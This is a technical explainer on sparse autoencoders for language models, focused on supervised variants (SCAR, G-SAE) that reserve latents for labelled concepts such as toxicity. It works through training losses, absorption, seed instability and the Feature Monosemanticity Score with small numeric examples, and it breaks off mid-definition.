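# Supervised sparse autoencoders for detecting and steering chosen concepts in language models

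## Sparse autoencoders and why a wanted concept can be missing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a latent, stands for one property of the text that a person could name, such as its language or the presence of an email address. When this is true, the list shows which properties the model's state encodes at a given word, and changing an entry changes what the model writes next.

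Ordinary SAE training uses no labels, so someone who wants a latent for toxic language has to train the SAE and then search for one. The search can fail because the SAE may have missed the concept. Supervised SAEs address this by adding a label loss, a training term computed from labelled text, which ties a chosen concept to a known latent.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block computes an update and adds it to what was there before:

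$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \text{update}_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector for one token after block $l$. The update has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The residual stream is the running vector that every block reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

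Most work on SAEs assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength with which the concept is present, and $b$ is a constant. If there were no more concepts than dimensions, every concept could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and reading one off would be easy. But a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 such directions, and text has far more properties than that.

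*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated a way around the limit in small artificial networks. Feature directions overlap slightly, which lets the network store more features than it has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because a strong presence of one concept looks like a weak presence of concepts with overlapping directions. The interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts occur at once, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the toy network's capacity growing as its features become sparser. The original work left open how much of this carries over to real language models. If it does, single coordinates of an activation will respond to several unrelated things, so anyone looking for a concept will first have to find its direction.

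### The autoencoder step by step

An SAE tries to recover the $d_i$ and $f_i$ from activations alone. It has two parts:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder compares the activation $x$ with $m$ learned vectors, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, producing one number for each. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The result is the code $z$. Its $m$ entries are called latents, and $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions $d$ of the activation. The decoder multiplies each active (nonzero) latent by its decoder column, a direction in activation space, and sums the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets.

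There are two common ways to get the zeros. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss then adds a penalty on the size of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values times a constant $\lambda$, which favours codes with few, small nonzero entries. SAE training usually holds the decoder columns at length 1, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the latents smaller and the columns longer, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces the penalty with a TopK activation, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each token. A realistic size is 16,384 latents with 64 active, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues,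 2026) used on the small language model GPT-2.

In a two-dimensional toy example, a sparse autoencoder has three latents, no offsets, encoder rows equal to the decoder columns, and TopK with $k = 1$. Its input is the activation $x = (1.0, 1.8)$.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder column | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Encoder output | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.04 |
| Code after TopK | 0 | 0 | 2.04 |

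The third encoder output is $0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 1.8 = 2.04$. This single number now represents the activation, and the reconstruction is $2.04 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.224, 1.632)$, with a squared error of about 0.08. With a plain ReLU, all three latents would stay active and the reconstruction would overshoot to $(2.224, 3.432)$. The overshoot is due to interference, in which each direction picks up part of the others' signal because three directions share two dimensions.

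### Detection, steering and two simpler tools

To detect a concept with an SAE is to read the value of its latent and compare it with a threshold. To steer is to change the activation while the model is running. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the latent's decoder column,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

where the steering strength $\alpha$ sets how far the push goes and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept. In the toy case, steering along latent 3 with $\alpha = 2$ moves the activation from $(1.0, 1.8)$ to $(2.2, 3.4)$, and all later blocks compute from the altered vector.

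Neither task strictly needs an SAE. A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a concept label from activations. It learns one weight vector $w$ and an offset $c$ from labelled examples and outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x + c)})$. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) caution in *A is for Absorption* that a successful probe does not prove that the model itself uses the information.

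A difference-in-means vector takes even less work. It is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. If the averages are $(2.0, 1.1)$ and $(0.8, 0.9)$, the vector is $(1.2, 0.2)$. People mostly use it for steering, by adding it to activations as with a decoder column. Its weakness is that it contains every systematic difference between the two sets of texts. If the toxic examples are also the informal ones, the vector points partly towards informality.

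Both tools start from labels and return a direction for the labelled concept. An SAE learns thousands of directions without labels, and the one somebody wants may not be among them.

### What the loss leaves open

The SAE loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, so training produces a latent for a concept such as toxicity only if that latent helps reconstruct activations sparsely. Even then, the latent's position is arbitrary, because reordering the latents along with their encoder rows and decoder columns doesn't change the loss. Rare concepts are less likely to get a latent, because one that is active on one token in ten thousand can reduce the average error only a little.

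In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how well SAEs recover known directions. They trained SAEs on artificial 768-dimensional activations, each built from about 60 directions on a fixed list. When the list had roughly 3,000 directions, the decoder columns of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). With roughly 12,000, the average was 0.18. Recovery also fell when a few directions were common and most were rare, as concepts are on the web. Results on artificial data cannot establish what happens in a language model, and Choi and colleagues say nobody knows which of their settings is closest to real activations.

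According to an online summary of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, the model recognised every London borough when asked, but the researchers could find latents for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents. Even a very large SAE can therefore lack an identifiable latent for a concept the model knows.

### Different seeds, different latents

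SAE training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in the seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Since the order of latents is arbitrary, they paired latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

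Only 42% of the latents were shared between two SAEs trained with different seeds. When the comparison was extended to nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared.

Many of the unshared latents have a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on stray characters inside longer words. Someone looking for the first latent would have found it with one seed but probably not with the other. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

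Later work is more encouraging. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted, for each latent of one SAE, how many of the other 95 had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents had a match in nearly all the other SAEs, and about 10% in almost none. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capitals or punctuation, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction. The stable ones more often tracked phrases and broader groups of meanings. Toxicity is a matter of meaning, so a latent for it is more likely to recur than these averages suggest. But close to 40% of latents fell between the two groups, and more training did not eliminate the unstable ones, whose share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

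A comparison at similar sparsity shows that the type of SAE makes a large difference. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. A JumpReLU is a ReLU with a learned threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
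| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, the types that reconstruct better are the less reproducible ones.

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The fraction of strictly matched latents rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Over the same range, the single best latent's ability to classify a given concept changed little. So the smaller runs usually contained a latent that was informative about the concept, but not necessarily the same one, and a latent's index in one SAE can't be used to find it in another.

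In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement between equally good SAEs to geometry. Days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curves or curved surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and no single direction covers a curve. An SAE has to cover it with several latents, and there are many equally valid ways to divide it among them. Gerasimov and colleagues report a compatible result, in which unstable latents differ from run to run but the region of activation space they jointly span recurs. On this account, steering suffers too, because a push along one latent moves the activation off the curve instead of along it.

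Better training methods can reduce the disagreement between seeds. Choi and colleagues optimised the code separately for each activation instead of using an encoder, which raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% for the dictionary and 35.9% for the codes compared with the average of six SAE types. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats such agreement as a precondition for recovering the true concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that a wanted concept is included, because every seed could produce the same dictionary with no feature for toxicity.

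### Splitting and absorption

A concept can also be present at the wrong breadth. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, a latent for mathematics may give way to separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is feature splitting. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Their test for a split trains a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and checks whether the F1 score jumps. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, with recall, the share of true cases flagged.)

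Feature splitting does little harm to someone who only wants to browse a dictionary, but it is a nuisance for someone who wants one latent for toxicity and has to find and combine separate latents for threats, insults and slurs. A smaller dictionary risks the opposite problem, a single latent that covers toxicity together with anger or swearing in general. Failures like these are the reason for measures such as the Feature Monosemanticity Score, which grades how well and how exclusively one latent captures a concept.

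Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to stand for a general concept but fails to activate in particular cases, where a more specific latent carries the concept's direction instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this using the first letter of a token, a concept with unambiguous labels. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few spelling examples, recorded the activation at the token being spelled, and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. For each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, they then took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

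In one example, a latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for "starts with S" and reached an F1 of 0.81, yet it was inactive on the token "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. The second latent's decoder column had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the second latent was active about five times as strongly, so it added a comparable amount of the "S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set the second latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than with any other latent. This effect disappeared when they first removed the probe direction from the latent.

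Sparsity itself rewards this arrangement, and a short calculation from the same paper shows why. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Give the two latents these weights, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

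The $e$ are encoder rows and the $d$ decoder columns. For any other word with "S" the activation is $f_1$, the code is $z = (1, 0)$, and the reconstruction is exact. For "short" the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The code is then $z = (1-\delta,\ 1)$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The reconstruction loss therefore cannot tell the honest dictionary from the absorbed one. The sparsity penalty can. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ that of another word with "S", its expected size is

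$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

and this falls as $\delta$ grows. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$ it drops from 0.30 to 0.25. The column $d_2$ is longer than 1 in this version. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 0.27 at full absorption, which is still the cheaper solution.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training a four-latent SAE on artificial data with these frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present. A looser dependence also weakened the latent. In a variant where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present, low enough to fall below a detection threshold.

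The same argument could apply to toxicity, although the experiments concern spelling. If a certain slur makes a text toxic wherever it occurs, sparsity favours a dictionary in which the slur's own latent carries the toxicity direction and the general toxicity latent stays off. A detector that relies on the general latent would then miss some of the plainest cases. In the spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues found this effect in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and found more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count probably underestimates the effect because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates, although they set its thresholds by inspecting examples.

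Reading a group of latents instead of one may not solve these problems. To test how stable such groups are, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of prompts. Each series starts with a plain noun, as in "This is a shovel", and then adds as many as five compatible adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on the noun should stay active while new ones also become active. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

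Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern. Many of the lost latents had fallen to around zero on the noun, with no sign of active suppression. The main results come from a model with 270 million parameters, but the trends held in models of up to 27 billion. It is unclear whether the SAE introduces this instability or the language model itself represents a yellow shovel differently. Either way, some of the latents chosen on one set of sentences can stop activating on slightly different ones.

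### Finding the concept afterwards

Even if training produces a good toxicity latent, it is one of 16,384 numbered but unnamed latents. The direct way to find it is to run labelled texts through the SAE and see which latent best separates the toxic texts from the harmless ones. Several competing methods exist for choosing that latent. This search requires labels, which unsupervised training was supposed to make unnecessary.

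The alternative is automatic labelling, in which another language model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description. The description is scored by how well it predicts the latent's activity on new text. This scales to thousands of latents, but the descriptions are less reliable than they sound. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some latents still got high scores. A labeller can also easily miss absorption. If it sees only the strongest examples of the "starts with S" latent, it has no evidence that "short" is an exception.

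A serious argument for unsupervised SAEs is that labels require somebody to have already thought of the concept. Choi and colleagues stress that SAEs need no predefined vocabulary, and they point to work that has used them to look for hidden biases in models and datasets and for candidate factors in medical data. Bhalla and colleagues searched an SAE for groups of latents that tend to occur together or to exclude one another. They recovered curved structures that they could also find with labelled examples, as well as new ones, including one for country abbreviations in Supreme Court citations, which hardly anyone would have thought to label.

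This argument seems decisive for an auditor who does not know what to look for, and a supervised latent would be little help there. The argument is much weaker for a content filter, where the concept is fixed in advance and labelled examples are available. One dictionary can also serve both aims, with a few latents reserved for labelled concepts and the rest trained as usual, without labels.

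## Tying a concept to one latent with a label loss

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary of this mixed kind in *SCAR* (Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder), with the first latent reserved for a labelled concept. SCAR is an ordinary SAE with one extra term in the training loss, which penalises mismatches between that latent and a label such as "toxic" or "not toxic". The language model stays frozen.

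### One supervised latent: SCAR

The language model is Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 blocks and activations of 4,096 numbers. SCAR reads the output of the feed-forward part of block 25 (counting from 0) before it is added to the residual stream. The group released a trained model on Hugging Face, under the account AIML-TUDA, that has 24,576 latents and keeps the 2,048 largest for each token. That is about 8% of the latents, compared with 0.4% in the GPT-2 SAE described earlier, so the code is only loosely sparse.

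SCAR uses the encoder and decoder of the previous section. With $h$ for the encoder outputs before TopK, its code is

$$z = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(h))$$

and training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \,\big/\, \lVert x\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad \text{where } p = \text{sigmoid}(h_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_0}}$$

The first loss is the reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the activation. The division puts the error on a fixed scale, where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error of an all-zero output. The toy activation $(1.0, 1.8)$ from the previous section has a squared error of about 0.08 and a squared length of 4.24, so its normalised error is about 0.02. Without the division, the balance between the two losses would depend on the length of a layer's activations.

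The second is the label loss, a binary cross-entropy. A sigmoid maps the encoder output $h_0$ of the first latent to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to the label $y$. The loss uses $h_0$ before TopK and ReLU are applied, so every token contributes, including those on which the latent ends up inactive.

### The label loss by hand

Take a token with $h_0 = 2$. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.881. If the text is toxic ($y = 1$), the loss is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$. If the text is harmless ($y = 0$), it is $-\log 0.119 = 2.127$. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss grows as $h_0$ grows, and for this loss the gradient has a simple form:

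$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial h_0} = \text{sigmoid}(h_0) - y$$

It is $-0.119$ for the toxic text and $+0.881$ for the harmless one. Training therefore raises the output a little for the toxic text and lowers it about seven times as strongly for the harmless one. A token that the latent already classifies confidently and correctly has hardly any influence.

The same formula works with labels between 0 and 1, such as toxicity scores. For a score of 0.3, the loss is lowest when $\text{sigmoid}(h_0) = 0.3$, or $h_0 = \log(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$. The loss there is still 0.61, compared with 1.53 at $h_0 = 2$, because it can approach zero only when the label is exactly 0 or 1.

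| Label $y$ | Best $h_0$ | Latent after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85, if TopK keeps it |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20, if TopK keeps it |

ReLU turns every negative output into zero. If the latent fits its labels, it therefore contributes nothing to the reconstruction of text with a score of 0.5 or less, and the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.3 appears only in $h_0$. Anyone who wants graded scores from SCAR has to read the encoder output before ReLU.

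### Several supervised latents: G-SAE

A year later, the same group introduced a successor, the Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich et al., 2025). G-SAE has as many latents as SCAR and keeps the same number of them, but differs in several other design choices.

| | SCAR | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Feed-forward output, block 25 | Residual stream, block 3 or 11 |
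| Supervised latents | 1 | One per concept, up to 24 |
| After TopK | ReLU | Sigmoid |
| Label loss uses | Encoder output, before TopK | Finished code, after TopK |
| Toxicity labels | Scores from 0 to 1 | 0 or 1, cut at 0.5 |

Moving to the residual stream matters because a feed-forward output contains only what that layer adds. If block 15 computes that a text is toxic, that information is in the residual stream but may not reappear in what block 25 adds. Härle and colleagues used block 3 for writing style and block 11 for everything else. They chose block 11 and 2,048 active latents by comparing how well different settings reduced toxic output, so these settings may not give the most readable dictionary.

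G-SAE reserves the first few latents, one for each concept, and averages the cross-entropy over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[\,y_i \log z_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-z_i)\,\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of supervised concepts. Each latent has its own yes-or-no label, so a text can be toxic and Shakespearean at once. By default the total is $\mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_c$, with equal weights. Equal weights do not give each concept the same influence in every run, however. The average divides the gradient for each latent by $n$, so with 24 concepts the force of 0.881 in the example above shrinks to 0.037, while the reconstruction loss stays as it was. Härle and colleagues also tried heavier weights on the labels, which improved how well the concepts were isolated and made the reconstruction slightly worse.

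The sigmoid makes the code readable by keeping every latent, supervised or not, between 0 and 1, which is also the range of the labels for the supervised latents. G-SAE uses the same number in the label loss and the decoder, whereas SCAR uses a different number in each.

### Latents that TopK drops

The paper writes the code as $\text{Sigmoid}(\text{TopK}(h))$, which causes a problem if taken literally. TopK sets the dropped entries to zero, and the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. The code would therefore have no zeros, and for every token, each of the 22,528 dropped latents would add half of its decoder column to the reconstruction.

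The released implementation avoids this. It selects the 2,048 largest encoder outputs, applies the sigmoid to those alone, and writes the results into a vector of zeros, so dropped latents are exactly zero. This leaves a gap between zero and the smallest surviving value, which makes a supervised latent in such an SAE closer to an on/off signal than a graded one. For example, if the smallest surviving output for a token is 1, every surviving latent has a value of at least $\text{sigmoid}(1) = 0.73$ and all the others have 0.

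Training is also affected when the toxicity latent drops out on a token from a toxic text. The latent's value is then 0 where the label is 1, so the cross-entropy contains $\log 0$ and is infinite (software libraries cap it at a large number). But this 0 is a constant that does not depend on the encoder weights, so the gradient is also zero. If G-SAE's training computes the label loss from this code, as the formula indicates, the loss is huge on the worst misses but does not correct them. This would be the normal case at the start of training, because a latent with random weights is among the top 2,048 of 24,576 only about one time in twelve.

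The gap probably slows learning more than it prevents it. Whenever the latent is in the top 2,048 on a toxic token, the gradient raises its output there and on similar tokens, so it reaches the top 2,048 on more of them. The trained G-SAEs did learn their labels, since the assigned latent was the best single predictor for all 26 concepts tested. Still, taking the label loss before TopK, as SCAR does, looks safer for rare concepts, because their latents have few chances to pass TopK on a positive example.

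### Where the labels come from

Härle and colleagues trained SCAR on three datasets. RealToxicityPrompts consists of short texts with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. Aegis contains texts labelled safe or unsafe. The Shakespeare data pairs original lines, labelled 1, with modern English versions, labelled 0.

For G-SAE, the group kept the toxicity and Shakespeare data and added pii-masking-300k, in which each word has one of 24 labels for personal information, such as names, telephone numbers and addresses, or the label "O" if none applies. They also made a mixed set, a quarter each of toxic, non-toxic, Shakespearean and modern texts. Every text in the mixed set needs a value for both concepts, but its source dataset provides a label for only one. If the missing label counts as 0, every line of Shakespeare becomes an example of non-toxic text, even if it contains insults.

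These collections train the whole dictionary, not just the reserved latents. Härle and colleagues trained each G-SAE for 100 passes over its own dataset, in batches of 2,048. The unsupervised latents in a toxicity G-SAE are therefore learned from the toxicity data, not from general text. Such a dictionary probably describes its training texts much better than it describes other text.

Toxic and harmless texts are rarely equally common, and without a correction, a latent could reach a fairly low loss by staying off everywhere. Both methods correct for this by oversampling, which shows examples of the rarer class more often. If one text in five is toxic, each toxic text has to appear four times as often as a harmless one to balance the classes. *ProbeSAE* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026) starts from sets that are already balanced, with 100,000 examples each for toxicity and sentiment.

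Oversampling also changes what the latent's value means. Showing toxic texts four times as often adds about $\log 4 = 1.39$ to the best output for every token, measured in log-odds, the scale of $h_0$. A value of 0.5 then means that toxic and harmless are equally likely in the balanced training data. Toxic texts are much rarer in real traffic, so a token with that value there is probably harmless.

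### One label for every token

An SAE processes one token at a time, but only the personal-information data has labels for single words. In the other datasets, each label applies to a whole text, and Härle and colleagues assign it to every token in that text. In a toxic sentence with one slur, the label loss therefore treats "the" and "of" as examples of toxicity too.

They argue that this should work because tokens in a sequence often share meaning and because, over many tokens, the effect of those unrelated to the concept will average out.

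To make the second reason exact, suppose "the" has practically the same activation in toxic and harmless texts. The encoder then gives it the same $h_0$ everywhere, and the average label loss is smallest when $\text{sigmoid}(h_0)$ equals the share of occurrences of "the" that carry the toxic label. In balanced data that share is one half, so $h_0$ settles at 0. SCAR's ReLU then outputs 0, so the latent correctly stays inactive on "the".

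So "averaging out" means settling at the overall share of positive labels, and the latent is silent only if that share has the right value. G-SAE's sigmoid turns an output of 0 into 0.5 if the latent survives TopK, and the result is 0 if it doesn't, so an uninformative word may still have a middling value. In the mixed dataset, where missing labels count as 0, only a quarter of the texts count as toxic, and neutral words settle at $h_0 = -1.10$.

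The argument holds only if unrelated words are equally common under both labels, and in collected text they often aren't. If a politician's name appears mostly in angry comments, with 80% of its occurrences in texts labelled toxic, the best output for that name is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, and the latent becomes active on the name itself. More data of the same kind does not help, because the average converges to 80% rather than 50%. Names and topics are much better balanced in the Shakespeare pairs, because both versions of a line have the same content and differ mostly in style.

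Rare words are a problem even in well-chosen data. A word that occurs in only one text has a toxic share of 100% if that text is toxic. Oversampling and 100 passes over the data both repeat the text. The encoder row has only 4,096 weights, so it can memorise some of these cases but not all.

Context also affects where the latent is active. The word "the" has a different activation after a slur than in a recipe, because attention has mixed in information about the slur. Training with the label loss can use this difference to teach the latent to stay active for the rest of the sentence. Härle and colleagues show examples from G-SAE in which the supervised toxicity latent is active throughout toxic prompts, while the second-best latent is active only on swear words. The supervised latent is therefore better suited to a filter that judges whole texts, while the second-best latent is more useful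 for finding the offending word.

Llama3-8B processes text from left to right, so its activations on the words before a slur cannot depend on the slur. If the latent is active on an opening "He" in a toxic prompt, it is equally active on an opening "He" in a harmless one. Labels for individual words would avoid these problems, but someone would have to produce them, and for toxicity or style it is often unclear which word should be labeled.

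### Which weights the labels train

The project page for *SCAR* says that "feature presence is enforced", which is true of the encoder. The page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* describes each reserved latent as "monosemantic by design", meaning that it stands for one concept only. The loss does not guarantee this, as the gradients show.

Write $w_0$ for the supervised latent's encoder row and $d_0$ for its decoder column. In SCAR,

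$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial w_0} = \big(\text{sigmoid}(h_0) - y\big)(x - b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_c}{\partial d_0} = 0$$

The left-hand expression is the gradient of logistic regression. If the label loss were the only loss, $w_0$ and its offset would become an ordinary linear probe, trained token by token. The reconstruction loss also acts on $w_0$, but only on tokens where the latent is active, so the trained $w_0$ is a compromise between predicting the label and helping to reconstruct the activation. In G-SAE, the left-hand expression is the same up to the factor $1/n$ on tokens where TopK keeps the latent.

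Like a linear probe, a supervised latent can detect a concept only if one direction in the activation separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The language model is frozen, so training on the labels cannot create such a direction.

The label loss directly affects only the latent's encoder row, the latent's own offset and, if the encoder subtracts it, the shared offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder row has 4,096 of the SAE's roughly 201 million weights.

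### What shapes the decoder column

The right-hand expression above matters most for steering. The label loss is computed before the decoder is applied, so it contributes no gradient to $d_0$. Reconstruction alone trains this column, which people later use for steering. Labels affect it only indirectly, by determining the tokens on which the latent is active.

As a simplified case, suppose an SAE has a single latent that is exactly 1 on toxic tokens and 0 on harmless ones. Its reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}} + d_0$ on toxic tokens and $b_{\text{dec}}$ on harmless ones. The plain squared error is smallest when $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the average harmless activation and $d_0$ is the difference-in-means vector, which was $(1.2, 0.2)$ in the previous section's example.

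A real SAE has thousands of other latents, and $d_0$ only has to account for what they don't. Suppose the first coordinate in the example stands for toxicity and the second for informality, and we add one unsupervised latent.

| Column of the other latent | How much more active it is on toxic tokens | What remains for $d_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| No other latent | – | (1.2, 0.2) |
| Informality, (0, 1) | 0.2 | (1.2, 0) |
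| Toxicity, (1, 0) | 1.2 | (0, 0.2) |

In the second row, the SAE improves on the difference in means because another latent represents the unwanted part, leaving only toxicity in the decoder column. This is a reason to train the supervised latent inside a dictionary instead of computing a direction from labels alone. In the third row, the other latent represents toxicity itself, and $d_0$ points towards informality. The label loss depends only on $h_0$, so it is the same in all three rows, and a perfect detector can have a decoder column that steers towards the wrong concept.

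The third row is an extreme case, because gradient descent normally splits the reconstruction between two latents that are active on the same tokens. Härle and colleagues did reduce toxic output by steering with G-SAE's decoder columns. But good detection is not evidence of a good decoder column, so detection and steering need separate tests.

### What stops other latents from carrying the concept

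Supervision does offer some protection against absorption. In the earlier calculation the latent for "starts with S" could fall silent on "short" at no cost in reconstruction, because the latent for "short" had the "S" direction built into its decoder column. Now add labels for "starts with S". Silence on "short" costs label loss, so training raises the general latent's output there, closing the gap in its encoder row. The reconstruction of "short" then becomes

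$$f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = (1+\delta) f_1 + f_2$$

which overshoots by $\delta f_1$. The reconstruction loss, which was indifferent to $\delta$ before, now favours $\delta = 0$. In this idealised case the labels repair the general latent and, through the reconstruction, the specific one as well.

There is no such pressure against another latent duplicating the concept. The label loss includes only the supervised latents, so it does not penalise an unsupervised latent for being active on exactly the same toxic tokens. Sparsity would normally discourage this duplication, but there is little competition for the 2,048 places available per token. Härle and colleagues found partial duplicates in their G-SAEs. One was the latent for swear words, which could still detect most toxicity. Another, in the Shakespeare G-SAE, responds to words like "shall" and identifies the style reasonably well. They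 suggest adding a loss term that penalises correlations between latents.

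## Measuring whether one latent carries the concept

Härle and colleagues devised the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) to measure how much of a concept sits in one latent rather than in its duplicates. The score, which has a maximum of 1, is high when a single latent predicts the concept well and the other latents add little. Computing it requires a trained SAE and a set of texts or words with a yes-or-no label for the concept.

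### Computing the score

The score comes from decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example by comparing one latent at a time with a threshold, and the first comparison is called the root. For each comparison, training chooses the latent and threshold that split the examples into the two least mixed groups. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is, and equals $2p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the group has the concept. It is 0.5 for a group that is half toxic and 0.18 for one that is 90% toxic.

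The first step is to train a decision tree on all the latents and record the accuracy of its root alone. This accuracy, $a_0$, is the capacity of the best latent. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 if half the examples have the concept.

Next, delete that latent, train a new tree on the rest and record the accuracy $a_1$ of the new root. The local score is

$$\text{FMS}_{\text{local}} = 2\,(a_0 - a_1)$$

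The score is 1 if accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5 after the deletion, which means that no other latent carries information about the concept, and 0 if another latent predicts the concept equally well. FMS@1 is computed after deleting one latent, and FMS@5 after deleting the best five in turn.

The third step returns to the first tree and lets it grow. If $c_i$ is its accuracy at depth $i$ and $n$ the depth at which it becomes almost perfect, the global score is

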